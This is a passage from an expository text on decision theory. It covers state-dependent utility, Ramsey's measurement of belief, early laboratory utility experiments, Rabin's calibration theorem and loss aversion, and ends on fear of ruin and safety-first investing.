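| Varying utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Dismissal has utility 0 throughout, and the utilities of the other posts change in the same proportions as high office. A bet that gives her high office only if the government wins has an expected utility of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 with steady utility and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with varying utility. For a bet that gives her high office only if the government loses, the expected utilities are 0.75 × 1 and 0.5 × 1.5, which both equal 0.75. The two descriptions also agree on every other bet on the election, so no such bet can show which is right. The observer could choose any degree of belief between 0 and 1 and adjust the utilities to fit, because her bets determine only the product of belief and utility.

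This is the problem of state-dependent utility, which the economist Edi Karni studied in the 1980s. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example with two currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next month, and an American finds the prospect of $100 in the first case as good as the prospect of $100 in the second. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value infers that she thinks the two cases equally likely. But yen are worth twice as many dollars in the first case, so she also finds the prospect of ¥10,000 in the first case as good as that of ¥20,000 in the second. An observer who assumes that yen have a constant value infers that her degree of belief in the first case is ⅔. Each observer gets a unique answer only because he has assumed which currency has a constant value.

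This is a serious problem for Savage, who measured belief by asking which event a person would rather stake a prize on. Ramsey has more to say in reply, because his outcomes can include the result of the election. Imagine offering the official these two gambles on a coin toss:

- high office with the government in power if heads, dismissal with the opposition in power if tails;
- dismissal with the government in power if heads, high office with the opposition in power if tails.

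She will be indifferent if her utilities are steady, but if they vary as in the table, she will prefer the gamble with high office under the opposition. So the coin can distinguish the two descriptions, but only if it decides both who wins the election and what job she gets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed a similar remedy, using imaginary options in which a separate lottery determines both the prize and the state of the world.

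Only Ramsey's all-powerful experimenter could offer such gambles, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that a person who believed in this experimenter would be unlikely to keep her other opinions. Bradley suggests asking her to choose *as if* the options were available, without changing her mind about anything else. That seems workable, but the observer then can't separate her beliefs from her utilities just by watching her bet on elections.

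*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) measures degrees of belief without a numerical scale of utility. Neth starts from Savage's comparison between two bets with the same prizes, and requires that a person who prefers betting on one event to betting on another with one pair of prizes has the same preference with every other pair. The American violates this requirement, because she is indifferent between the two cases when the prizes are in dollars but not when they are in yen. The official satisfies it, because every post appeals to her less by the same proportion if the government wins. Neth's method would therefore assign her a degree of belief of 0.25 that the government will win, even if her actual degree of belief is 0.5. The method gives a unique answer only because Neth takes a preference for betting on a loss as a sign that she thinks a loss more likely.

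### Does the method assume what it should prove?

Ramsey infers degrees of belief from choices by assuming that the person maximises expected utility. Using the resulting numbers as evidence that people maximise expected utility, or ought to, would therefore be circular. Neth makes a practical version of this objection. People who already maximise expected utility do not need advice to do so, and for anyone else Ramsey's method yields no degrees of belief from which to work out the advice.

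There are many such people. Neth cites an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete (1998) with the following two lotteries:

- a 5 per cent chance of $12, a 5 per cent chance of $14 and a 90 per cent chance of $96;
- a 10 per cent chance of $12, a 5 per cent chance of $90 and an 85 per cent chance of $96.

The lottery with the 90 per cent chance of $96 gives at least as good a chance as the other lottery of winning any given sum or more, and for some sums it gives a better chance. Most subjects chose the other lottery. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less would never do this, but it would be odd to conclude that these people had no degrees of belief.

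Ramsey called the psychology behind his method "a useful approximation to the truth", especially for "our self-conscious or professional life". He also thought that all measurement involves some hypothesis or fiction, and that psychology may use one if physics may. Elliott takes him to mean that expected utility describes the choices people make after reflection, when they are neither drunk nor distressed. This is a good defence of using expected utility to measure belief, but it does not justify the rule of maximizing expected utility.

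Neth's method can measure the beliefs of people who don't maximise expected utility. Suppose Ann would rather bet on rain than on any 29 of 100 equally likely tickets, but would rather bet on any 31 tickets than on rain. Her degree of belief in rain is then about 0.3, and a lottery with more tickets would give a more exact figure. Only her choices between simple bets like these have to be consistent. An adviser could use her degrees of belief to help her with harder decisions. But the method requires events that can be divided without limit, and it doesn't measure how much she wants anything.

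Researchers can test how good Ramsey's approximation is by working out a person's utilities from a few of her choices, then using those utilities to predict her other choices. Two groups tried this in the laboratory soon after the Second World War.

### Poker dice at Harvard

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran their experiment at Harvard in 1949 and published it in 1951 as *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*. Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard received a dollar at the start of each session to gamble with. A card showed them a poker hand and a sum of money. Knowing the odds, they could refuse the bet or roll five dice. If they rolled, they won the money by beating the hand and lost 5¢ otherwise.

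Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize until a player accepted the bet about half the time, and took this to mean that he was indifferent. They gave refusing the bet a utility of 0 and losing 5¢ a utility of −1. If the chance of winning was one in three, the prize M that made a player indifferent had to satisfy

⅓u(M) − ⅔ = 0, so u(M) = 2.

They varied the odds to find the sums of money with utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101 for fourteen of the fifteen players. The remaining player, an undergraduate, chose too erratically to yield a curve.

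Most of the students had concave curves, while most of the guardsmen had convex ones, which grew steeper as the sums rose. The Harvard Crimson reported in April 1950 that the students had insisted on fair odds, but the guardsmen would bet without them. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices in a more complicated game with two hands to beat. They admitted that the predictions "are not so good as might be hoped", though generally in the right direction.

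In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), Davidson, Siegel and Suppes doubted that this experiment had measured utility on an interval scale. Nearly every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so any liking or distaste for gambling would have distorted the curves as much as possible. Mosteller and Nogee had also assumed that the players' degrees of belief matched the stated odds. As they pointed out, they could equally well have assumed that utility was proportional to money and used the same choices to calculate degrees of belief.

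### Nonsense syllables at Stanford

In 1954, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel followed Ramsey's method to avoid these problems. They hired nineteen male Stanford students, ostensibly to staple papers for a dollar an hour, and offered each of them the chance to gamble with two hours' wages instead. Without telling the students, they had promised the employment office that nobody would average less than $2 a session.

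Davidson and colleagues first had to find an event that the students believed to degree ½. In trials, most people preferred to bet on one side of a coin, or on odd or even numbers on a die. They may have thought that outcome more likely, or just liked winning on it. The experimenters finally had dice made with a nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three. All nineteen students passed Ramsey's swap test with these dice, to within a cent. Runs of luck still affected their choices, so the experimenters used three such dice in turn and put off most of the rolls until the student had made all his choices.

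They gave losing 4¢ a utility of −1 and winning 6¢ a utility of 1. They then looked for a loss that, in an even gamble with winning 6¢, was as good as losing 4¢ for certain. Its utility had to be −3, because −1 is halfway between −3 and 1. From there they compared pairs of gambles to find the sums with utilities of 3, −5 and 5. A student might prefer one gamble at 11¢ and switch to the other at 12¢, so each sum came out as a range. These are the results for two of the students, in cents, with those for someone who cares only about expected money:

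| Utility | Expected money | Subject 1 | Subject 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 14 to 18 | 31 to 36 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 to 12 | 12 to 18 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| −3 | −14 | −11 to −10 | −12 to −11 |
| −5 | −24 | −18 to −15 | −34 to −30 |

The scale also predicted choices that the experimenters had not used to build it. For example, they asked Subject 1 to choose between two even gambles, one on losing 4¢ or winning some sum x, and the other on winning 6¢ or 11¢. To maximise expected money, he should take the gamble with x only if x is more than 21¢. His utilities implied that he would switch to it when x was somewhere between 14¢ and 18¢, and he did.

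Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all the checks. Of the four who failed, two had not really wanted to gamble with their pay, and the other two were tense and said they had no system. Davidson and colleagues retested eight of the fifteen a few days to several weeks later, and seven gave substantially the same answers, including three who repeated their earlier results exactly.

Twelve of the fifteen students had curves that were clearly not straight, and none had a curve that was concave throughout. Moscati counts ten curves convex for gains and concave for losses, like Subject 1's, two the other way round, and three roughly straight. Subject 1's utility rose from −1 to 1 with another 10¢, but from 1 to 3 with only 5¢ or 6¢ more. Most of these students would have paid a little extra both for a chance of a small win and to avoid a small loss.

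This is good evidence that expected utility can describe some people's choices better than expected money does, but the test was fairly lenient. Measuring the first loss required a choice between a gamble and a sure thing, so a taste for gambling could still distort it. If the first check failed, the experimenters changed that loss by a cent and tried again, which they had to do for about a third of the students. They left out the other checks that involved a sure thing. Some of the ranges were very wide. For one student, the loss with a utility of −5 could be anywhere between 7¢ and 18¢.

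Davidson and colleagues then measured belief, as Ramsey had proposed. They gave seven of the students a die that could land on only four sides, so that each side had a chance of ¼, and measured their degree of belief in one side with three different sets of prizes. The three results agreed for five students. Four of these five had a degree of belief below 0.25, including one whose degree of belief was between 0.17 and 0.18. An observer who assumed that these students believed the stated odds would have got their utilities wrong.

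### Music records

The 1954 method worked only for prizes, such as money, that the experimenters could adjust in small steps. Ramsey had wanted a method that would work for anything a person might want. In early 1955 Davidson and Suppes tried to measure how much seven Stanford music students wanted various classical LPs by offering them gambles with the records as prizes. They also set out to predict further choices from the measured utilities (Davidson and Suppes 1956, *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*).

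The experiment largely failed. Moscati reports that many of the students' choices were circular, so that a student would prefer one record to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Numbers can't represent such preferences, and it was hard even to rank the records, let alone measure the differences in utility between them. This was probably because most of the students found the records too similar. If so, the failure doesn't show that only money has a measurable utility, since an official choosing between high office and dismissal would have no such trouble. But nobody had yet shown that Ramsey's method worked for anything except small sums of money.

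Davidson and Marschak, in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, addressed a more general problem, that people offered the same options twice don't always choose the same one. Some economists tried to replace fixed preferences with probabilities of choosing one option over another, but according to Moscati they had largely abandoned this approach by the mid-1960s. In 1961 Suppes himself admitted that the experiments were too fragile to support the "massive claims sometimes made for utility theory", and called for studies of people making weighty decisions. He expected researchers in government and industry to begin such studies soon, but they did not.

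## How can a maximiser of expected utility be cautious?

A person with a concave utility curve turns down some gambles that would pay her more on average, as the woman with square-root utility did when she preferred a sure £150 to a coin toss for £400. The same thing happens with any number of prizes and any odds. By a result called Jensen's inequality, if the curve is concave, the average utility of a gamble's payoffs is never more than the utility of their average. If X is the uncertain payoff, u the utility curve and E the average weighted by probability, then

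E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]).

This is because a concave curve never rises above a straight line that touches it. If the line touches the curve at the gamble's expected value m and has slope s, then every payoff x satisfies u(x) ≤ u(m) + s(x − m). When we average both sides over the payoffs, the differences x − m average to zero, so the gamble's expected utility is at most u(m). The gamble is therefore never better than getting m for certain, and it is worse unless the curve is straight over the whole range of payoffs.

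The proof doesn't assume that she dislikes risk in itself. She ranks gambles by their average utility, so it makes no difference to her how far apart the utilities lie. The woman with square-root utility found a sure £100 exactly as good as the coin toss for £400. A coin toss between £64 and £144 is just as good to her, since the utilities of those sums, 8 and 12, also average 10. The narrower gamble has an expected value of £104 and the wider one £200, so she needs more money on average as the prizes move apart, but only enough to keep her average utility the same. She is risk averse in money and indifferent to risk in utility. (Some philosophers think that a reasonable person could dislike risk in utility as well, which would take her outside the theory.)

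### Bernoulli's fair bet

Bernoulli inferred from the concavity of his curve that nobody should accept a fair bet, since it makes both players worse off. He called this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether". In his example, two players own 100 ducats each and stake 50 on an even chance, so each will end up with either 50 ducats or 150. With logarithmic utility, this prospect is as good as a sure fortune of √(50 × 150), or about 86.6 ducats. Each man therefore loses the equivalent of 13.4 ducats by agreeing to play, although the game only moves money from one to the other.

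If one of the players starts with 200 ducats, his certainty equivalent is √(150 × 250), or about 193.6 ducats. The bet costs him only about 6.4 ducats because he is risking a quarter of his fortune instead of half.

Bernoulli also worked out how favourable a bet must be before a man should take it. If he owns a ducats and has an even chance of winning g, he should stake no more than ag/(a + g). With 100 ducats, he should risk at most 33.3 to win 50, and he should stake 50 only if he could win at least 100.

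### Measuring caution

To compare the caution of two people, we need a measure of how sharply their curves bend. The second derivative u″, the rate at which the slope changes, won't do by itself because it depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and the statistician John Pratt therefore divided it by the slope u′. At wealth w, the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion is

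A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w).

The minus sign makes it positive for a concave curve.

The measure gives a quick estimate of what a risk costs. Suppose that someone faces a small fair gamble, and let σ² be its variance, the average of the squared gains and losses. Let π be the sure sum she would pay to avoid it. Paying π lowers her utility by about π × u′(w). Taking the gamble lowers her expected utility by about −½σ² × u″(w), since the effects of the slope on gains and losses cancel and only the bend remains. The two are equal when

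π ≈ ½σ² × A(w).

For Bernoulli's logarithm, u′ = b/w and u″ = −b/w², so A(w) = 1/w. The variance of his bet is 50² = 2,500. For the player with 100 ducats, the formula gives ½ × 2,500 × 0.01 = 12.5 ducats, compared with the exact 13.4. For the player with 200, it gives 6.25, which is closer to the exact 6.35 because the stake is smaller relative to his wealth. Square-root utility has A(w) = 1/(2w), half the value for the logarithm. A player with that utility and 100 ducats would pay 6.7 ducats to avoid the bet.

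The formula squares the stake, so caution fades quickly as stakes shrink. If the player with 100 ducats bets 5 ducats instead of 50, the cost of the risk falls from about 13 ducats to about an eighth of a ducat, which a slight advantage in the bet can offset.

### Caius and his cargo

Bernoulli's merchant Caius has bought goods in Amsterdam that he could sell in St. Petersburg for 10,000 rubles. Five in every hundred ships that make the voyage at that time of year are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the expected loss is 500. Caius thinks this price outrageous and must decide whether to pay it.

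If he has x rubles besides the cargo, insurance leaves him with x + 9,200 for certain. Without it, he has a 95 per cent chance of x + 10,000 and a 5 per cent chance of x. With logarithmic utility, the two options are equally good when

(x + 10,000)¹⁹ × x = (x + 9,200)²⁰,

which gives x ≈ 5,043. He should insure if he has less than that, and otherwise carry the risk himself.

We can use the same equation to work out who should sell him the policy. An insurer with y rubles will end up with y + 800 if the ship arrives and y − 9,200 if it sinks. If y is 9,200 more than x, these are the two fortunes Caius would face uninsured, so the insurer needs at least 5,043 + 9,200 = 14,243 rubles.

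Suppose Caius has 2,000 rubles and the insurer has 20,000. Insurance lowers Caius's expected wealth from 11,500 rubles to 11,200. But the uninsured voyage is worth only about 10,972 to him, so insuring gains him the equivalent of 228 rubles. The insurer gains 300 rubles in expected money, which is worth about 129 to him after allowing for the risk. Both benefit from the contract, although it creates no money.

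At a premium of 600 rubles, Caius should insure if he has less than 20,478 rubles, and only somebody with more than 29,878 should insure him. So a lower premium attracts more merchants but fewer insurers. If the premium is below 500 rubles, no one with a concave utility curve should sell the policy, however rich.

### Rabin's theorem

Bernoulli's examples involve a large part of a person's fortune, but many people also refuse small bets that favour them, such as an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. A person with logarithmic utility and wealth w should refuse this bet only if (w − 100)(w + 110) is no more than w², which means w is $1,100 or less. Hardly anyone is that poor if wealth includes the ability to earn, as it does for Bernoulli.

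We could try to explain the refusal by giving the person a more sharply curved utility function. The bet has an expected gain of $5 and a variance of about 11,000, so by the Arrow–Pratt formula she refuses it if A(w) is at least about 0.0009. If she has $20,000, that minimum is about 18 times the risk aversion implied by logarithmic utility. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that a person who is this cautious about small bets at every level of wealth must be absurdly cautious about larger ones.

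The Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson had found the same problem in 1988, and Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) retell his example in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*. Suppose a woman is indifferent between an extra $1 for certain and an even chance of nothing or $3, however much money she already has. The curve u(x) = 1 − 0.618ˣ fits these preferences. If she starts with nothing, the first dollar adds 0.382 to her utility, but even unlimited wealth could add no more than 1. A one-in-four chance of $1 million therefore adds at most 0.25 to her expected utility, so she must prefer the sure dollar.

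Rabin's theorem doesn't depend on a particular curve. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simple derivation. If a woman refuses to risk $100 for $110 at wealth w, then

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Because her curve is concave, each of the 110 dollars above w adds at least as much utility as a dollar does at w + 110. Each of the 100 dollars below w adds at most as much as a dollar does at w − 100. Hence

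110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100).

So a dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much to her when she is $210 richer. If she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the same holds for each further $210. Once she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1/13,000 as much to her as it was at the start.

Let one unit be the utility of an extra dollar at her present wealth. The next $210 she gains can add at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains adds at most 210 × 11 = 2,310 units, so no prize can be worth more than that to her. The first $210 she loses lowers her utility by at least 210 units, the second by at least 231, and the third by at least 254. After eight such losses, she has lost $1,680 and at least 2,400 units. She must therefore refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $1,680, however much she might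 win.

Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, get a stronger result by comparing the utility of whole $110 stretches instead of the slopes at their ends. By their argument, a possible loss of $880 is enough to make her refuse any prize. They also recalculated Rabin's table. Each column below is for a person who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning the sum at the top. Each entry is a prize that she must also refuse if she has an even chance of winning it or losing the sum on the left.

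| Possible loss | Refuses to win $101 | Refuses to win $105 | Refuses to win $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $415 | $483 | $601 |
| $800 | $866 | $1,280 | $6,716 |
| $1,000 | $1,107 | $1,918 | any sum |
| $2,000 | $2,491 | any sum | any sum |
| $4,000 | $6,694 | any sum | any sum |
| $8,000 | any sum | any sum | any sum |

Turning down a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 seems ordinary, but turning down one between losing $1,000 and winning $10 million would seem very strange.

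### Who refuses at every level of wealth?

Rabin's argument works even if a person refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth. This matters because one might doubt that many people would keep refusing it however rich they became. Suppose that a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 only while she has less than $300,000. Balter and colleagues calculate that, with $290,000, she must refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning more than $23 million. *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours*, an essay on an internet forum, uses a much narrower range. Its character, Neville, refuses to risk $50 to win $55 until he has $20,000. With $15,000, he must then refuse an even chance of losing $1,500 or winning $150,000.

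One commenter on the essay replied that if a client with $345,000 in the bank turned down a bet of $100 against $105, a decision analyst would explain the mathematics and expect him to change his mind. This is a good defence of expected utility as advice. Someone with steady finances who wants to follow the theory should take small favourable bets, unless they are too much trouble to arrange or she distrusts the person offering them. (If she thinks her chance of winning $110 rather than losing $100 is below 0.476, she should refuse even if her utility is proportional to money.) But the reply doesn't explain why so many people refuse.

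Harrison and colleagues tested whether a person stays cautious as she gets richer. They recruited 590 students at Georgia State University and varied the amount of money each had at stake. A student might choose between a sure $15 and an even chance of $7 or $25, and later between a sure $135 and an even chance of $127 or $145. In both cases, a student who gambled risked $8 to win $10. The estimated probability of choosing the safe option fell from 0.68 when the sure sum was $15 to 0.33 when it was $135, so these students did not meet Rabin's condition.

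The result is a problem for Rabin, but it doesn't really support a utility curve for total wealth. If a student owns $5,000 and applies Bernoulli's logarithm to his total wealth, he should take both gambles, since an extra $120 hardly changes his position. If he applies it only to the money on offer, he should refuse the first and take the second. The first gamble then has a certainty equivalent of √(7 × 25), or about $13.2, and the second has one of √(127 × 145), or about $135.7. The students' choices seem to fit the second calculation better.

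Other groups did stay cautious. In an earlier version of the paper, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2016) also tested a large sample of Danish adults, a population they considered arguably more interesting than college students, and could not reject Rabin's assumption for them. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with much larger sums, which Cox, Sadiraj and two colleagues published in 2013. Most of the 41 German students preferred a sure sum to an even chance of €110 more or €100 less, at each of six sure sums from €3,000 to €110,000. Most of the 30 Indian students likewise declined to risk 20 rupees to win 30, with sure sums from 100 to 6,000 rupees. A day's pay was then 50 rupees.

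These results support Rabin's assumption over a wide range. In the German experiment, however, the experimenters could afford such sums only by using a casino to pay them out with a small probability. Harrison and colleagues object that this made the students' supposed wealth extremely risky, and perhaps hypothetical from the students' point of view. The choices of people who really own €110,000 would be better evidence.

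People also don't always make the same choice twice, as the experimenters of the 1950s found, so some refusals of small bets could be accidents. But according to *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), predictions from small-stakes choices to larger stakes remain counterintuitive even when choice is partly random.

### Utility of income

Cox and Sadiraj reply instead that the axioms of expected utility don't specify what the prizes are, and that Rabin's proof works only if they are levels of total wealth. If a person assigns utility to the amount she wins or loses, her refusals of the small bet at different levels of wealth all concern the same short stretch of her utility curve, so we can't join many stretches into one long curve.

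Their example is a person whose utility for winning y dollars is y⁰·⁹ if y is at least 1, and 0.9y + 0.1 otherwise, including when y is a loss. She will accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the prize is at least about $149, so she refuses the bet when the prize is $110, whatever her wealth. But she will accept an even chance of losing $1,680 if the prize is at least $3,412, which is not absurd. So Rabin's theorem refutes one version of expected-utility theory, in which a concave curve for final wealth explains everything.

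Experimenters had in practice been using utility of income for decades. The utility curves of the Stanford students who gambled for pennies in 1954 bent noticeably within a few cents of zero, which no sensible curve for a person's whole fortune could do.

This reply leaves wealth out of the calculation. A pauper and a millionaire with the same utility curve would make the same choices, so the reply gives up Bernoulli's explanation of why a poor man should sell his lottery ticket and a rich man should buy it. Cox and Sadiraj bring wealth back by letting utility depend on initial wealth and income separately, rather than on their sum. In their second example, the agent also refuses the small bet at every level of wealth and accepts a bet of $1,680 against $3,412.

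A more serious worry is that two descriptions of the same prospect can lead to different choices. Suppose a person receives €11 and may then risk €10 on an even chance of winning another €11. She ends up with €11 if she declines, and with either €1 or €22 if she accepts. She would face the same final amounts if she received €1 and then had to choose between a sure €10 and an even chance of nothing or €21. A person who cares only about how much money she ends up with must make the same choice in both cases. Under utility of income she may choose differently, because only the first description contains a loss.

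### Is it the loss that people mind?

Rabin thought that people refuse small bets mainly because of *loss aversion*: a loss weighs more with them than a gain of the same size. If a person counts each dollar lost as two, risking $10 to win $11 feels like risking $20, so she refuses. But she will risk $100 to win $250. Her caution comes from a sudden bend in the curve at her present wealth, and the bend moves with her as she gets richer.

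Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from its rivals with 77 students in Rotterdam. When they offered an even chance of losing €10 or winning €11, 88 per cent refused. One possible reason was that the students gave an even chance of winning less weight than ½. A person who gives it a weight below 10/21, or about 0.476, refuses the bet even if her utility is a straight line. They therefore measured the chance of winning that each student weighted as ½, which averaged 0.63. When they offered the bet again with that chance, 74 per cent still refused.

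People often weight the probabilities of gains and losses differently, so the experimenters made a second correction for this. The chance of winning now averaged 0.52, and 87 per cent refused. The students' utility for money was roughly linear over these small sums, so its curvature couldn't explain the refusals either.

Finally, the students faced the two descriptions of the same prospect, with the chance of winning corrected for each person. When the gamble contained a loss of €10, 78 per cent took the safe option. When the experimenters described the same final amounts as gains, 62 per cent did. This is evidence against any theory in which only final wealth matters. But the difference is modest, about twelve students, and many people remained cautious when there was no loss to fear. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that the other causes they suspected play no part in the refusals, which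 seems a stronger claim than these figures support.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, studied the question outside the university by combining the choices people in Paraguay made in an experiment with survey data on their incomes. Her results also make more sense if people judge a gamble by itself than if they add it to everything else they have.

Cox and Sadiraj doubt that loss aversion can fully solve the problem. They prove a more general theorem that covers theories with concave curves for gains, including some that don't average utilities by probability. If people refused particular favourable gambles over gains alone at every level of winnings, those theories would have absurd consequences too. Loss aversion couldn't prevent this, because the gambles involve no losses. Whether people behave this way is a question for experiment, but the 62 per cent in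 Rotterdam suggests that they might.

Another question is how loss aversion should change with the stakes. A person who always counts losses double will refuse to risk $10,000 to win $11,000, which is not absurd. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) proposes a model in which the extra weight on losses shrinks as the gamble grows, so a person refuses a small bet but accepts larger versions of it. This avoids Rabin's conclusion, but most people seem to become more wary as stakes rise.

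A loss-averse person can maximise expected utility, because Ramsey's outcomes include everything she cares about, and having lost €10 can be part of an outcome. If she would mind the loss itself, beyond being €10 poorer, refusing the bet may well maximise her expected utility. But if she agrees on reflection that the two descriptions in Rotterdam lead to the same outcomes, and still chooses differently depending on the description, no single set of utilities for those outcomes can represent her choices. The economist Ariel Rubinstein would extend the name "expected utility" to cases like hers, while Bleichrodt and colleagues reserve it for people who have a fixed point of reference. This disagreement is partly about terminology, but it would still help her to notice that her choice can depend on how the options are described.

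### A small bet among larger risks

So far we have treated the person's other wealth as fixed, but real people may lose their jobs, fall ill or see their houses lose value. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) shows that plausible levels of such risk make refusing small bets even harder to justify. When a person takes her other risks into account, refusing a small bet can leave her with a lower chance of reaching any given level of wealth. Expected-utility theory rules out such a choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, as do most rival theories.

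A bet she could lose can still reduce her chance of a bad year. Suppose that her wealth next year is equally likely to be above or below the middle of its range. With each further $10, the chance of being at least that far below the middle falls by 5 per cent of its previous value, and the same is true above the middle. She then takes a bet with an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. If she loses, a bad year of any given size becomes about 5.3 per cent more likely, because her other wealth can fall short by $10 less and still produce it. If she wins, it becomes about 5.5 per cent less likely. On average, the bet makes every large shortfall slightly less likely and, by similar arithmetic, every large surplus slightly more likely.

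So she should take the bet no matter how concave her utility curve is. If she still refuses, either she is considering the bet apart from her other risks, or she cares about something besides the money.

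## How does the theory represent fear of bankruptcy?

Bankruptcy usually harms a person beyond the money she loses. Suppose a trader has assets of £10,000 and can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining £12,000 or losing £10,000. Her average gain, in thousands of pounds, is ½ × 12 − ½ × 10 = 1, so she should accept if she cares only about money and values each thousand equally. But losing would also put her out of business, and she values staying in business at £5,000. Losing is therefore as bad for her as £15,000 is good, and the gamble is worth ½ × 12 − ½ × 15 = −1.5, so she should decline.

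Each thousand pounds is worth the same to her as long as she is solvent, so her caution doesn't come from diminishing marginal utility. If she cared only about money, she would accept the gamble at any chance of winning above 10/22, or about 45 per cent. Because she also values the business, she needs a chance above 15/27, or about 56 per cent.

### Disgrace and lost opportunities

A business owner may value staying in business because she minds bankruptcy itself, perhaps for the disgrace or because her grandfather founded the firm. "Penniless and bankrupt" is then a worse outcome for her than "penniless after giving everything to charity", and would be even if she planned to retire the next day.

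Or she may care only about money, and need her capital to earn more of it. Suppose that a contract next year will bring a sure profit of 5 to any trader who can put up at least 10. If she cares only about how much she will have after that, the utility of having w today is

V(w) = w if w is less than 10, and w + 5 if w is 10 or more.

Her 10 is therefore worth 15 to her now. The gamble would leave her with either 22, worth 27, or nothing, worth 0. The average is 13.5, so gambling is again 1.5 worse than declining. The step in her utility curve comes entirely from what she can do with the money next year.

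An observer who sees only this refusal can't tell which reason she has. He could find out more by promising to lend her 10, free of interest, if she fails. She could then take the contract even after losing, and the gamble would be worth ½ × 27 + ½ × 5 = 16, compared with 15 for declining. If she still refuses, she probably minds the bankruptcy itself. (An adviser must also take care to count the contract only once, since the utility she gives to bankruptcy may already include it.)

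The same contract can make a poorer trader reckless. Someone with 8 is 2 short of the capital he needs. If he takes an even chance of winning 2 or losing 3, he loses ½ on average, but his expected utility is ½ × 15 + ½ × 5 = 10, compared with 8 if he declines. His position is much like that of Bernoulli's prisoner, who needed a fixed sum to buy his freedom.

### When lenders bear the loss

In most countries, the law gives a company's owners limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they put in. Suppose that the trader owns such a company, and that 8 of its 10 came from lenders. If she wins, the company has 22, repays 8 and leaves her with 14, so she gains 12. If she loses, she loses only her 2 and the lenders lose their 8. Her average gain is ½ × 12 − ½ × 2 = 5. The lenders lose 4 on average, which is the difference between her gain of 5 and the company's gain of 1.

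She would also accept some gambles that are bad for the company. An even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10 costs the company 3 on average, but it brings her ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 because she bears only 2 of the loss. Her payoff is flat until the company's assets cover its debts, then rises with each additional pound. This curve bends upward, so she gains from a wider spread of results even if her utility is proportional to money.

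Future business still gives her some reason to be careful. If it is worth 5 to her, she loses 7 when the company fails, and the original gamble is worth ½ × 12 − ½ × 7 = 2.5. She should decline only if the business is worth more than 10. Being close to bankruptcy makes people careful only if they would bear enough of the loss, so an owner who has little of her own money left in a company and doesn't expect much from its future may have good reason to gamble with it.

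### The price of a small risk of ruin

In 1977 the game theorist Robert Aumann and the economist Mordecai Kurz proposed a measure that they called *fear of ruin*. For a person with wealth x and utility curve u, it is

[u(x) − u(0)] / u′(x),

where u′(x) is the utility of a little extra money. They set u(0) to zero, which leaves u(x)/u′(x).

Suppose that someone with wealth x can gain a small sum h by accepting a small probability q of losing everything. The gain adds about h × u′(x) to her expected utility, and the risk subtracts about q × [u(x) − u(0)]. These are equal when h is q times her fear of ruin, which is [u(x) − u(0)] / u′(x). If she has £10,000 and her utility is proportional to money, her fear of ruin is £10,000, so she would want about £10 to accept one chance in a thousand of losing it all. With square-root utility, her fear of ruin is £20,000 and she would want about £20. With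 Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, no sum would be enough, because utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, which makes ruin infinitely bad.

The measure also distinguishes the trader's different situations:

| What the trader loses if the firm fails | Fear of ruin |
|---|---|
| Her own 10 | 10 |
| Her own 10 and business worth 5 | 15 |
| Only the 2 she put in | 2 |
| The 2 she put in and business worth 5 | 7 |

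The Arrow–Pratt measure is zero in all four cases because her utility curve is straight around her present wealth. It measures only how much the curve bends at that point, while fear of ruin depends on the whole drop to zero.

Aumann and Kurz needed the measure for a theory of taxation in which people can threaten to destroy their own wealth instead of letting others tax it. In such bargaining, the person who fears ruin more tends to get less. Suppose that two people can share £90 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. John Nash's solution maximises the product of their utilities, which makes the two people's fears of ruin equal. If one person's utility is proportional to money and the other's is proportional to its square root, the first gets £60 and the second £30.

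### Safety first

The economist A. D. Roy wanted a rule for investors that didn't require a utility curve at all. In "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (1952), he remarked that a man who asks for advice won't be grateful to hear that he should maximise expected utility. Roy's investor chooses a level d that would count as disaster and tries to make the chance of ending up there, or lower, as small as he can. If he knows only the mean m and standard deviation σ of his final wealth X, and m is above d, a result called Chebyshev's inequality gives

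P(X ≤ d) ≤ σ²/(m − d)².

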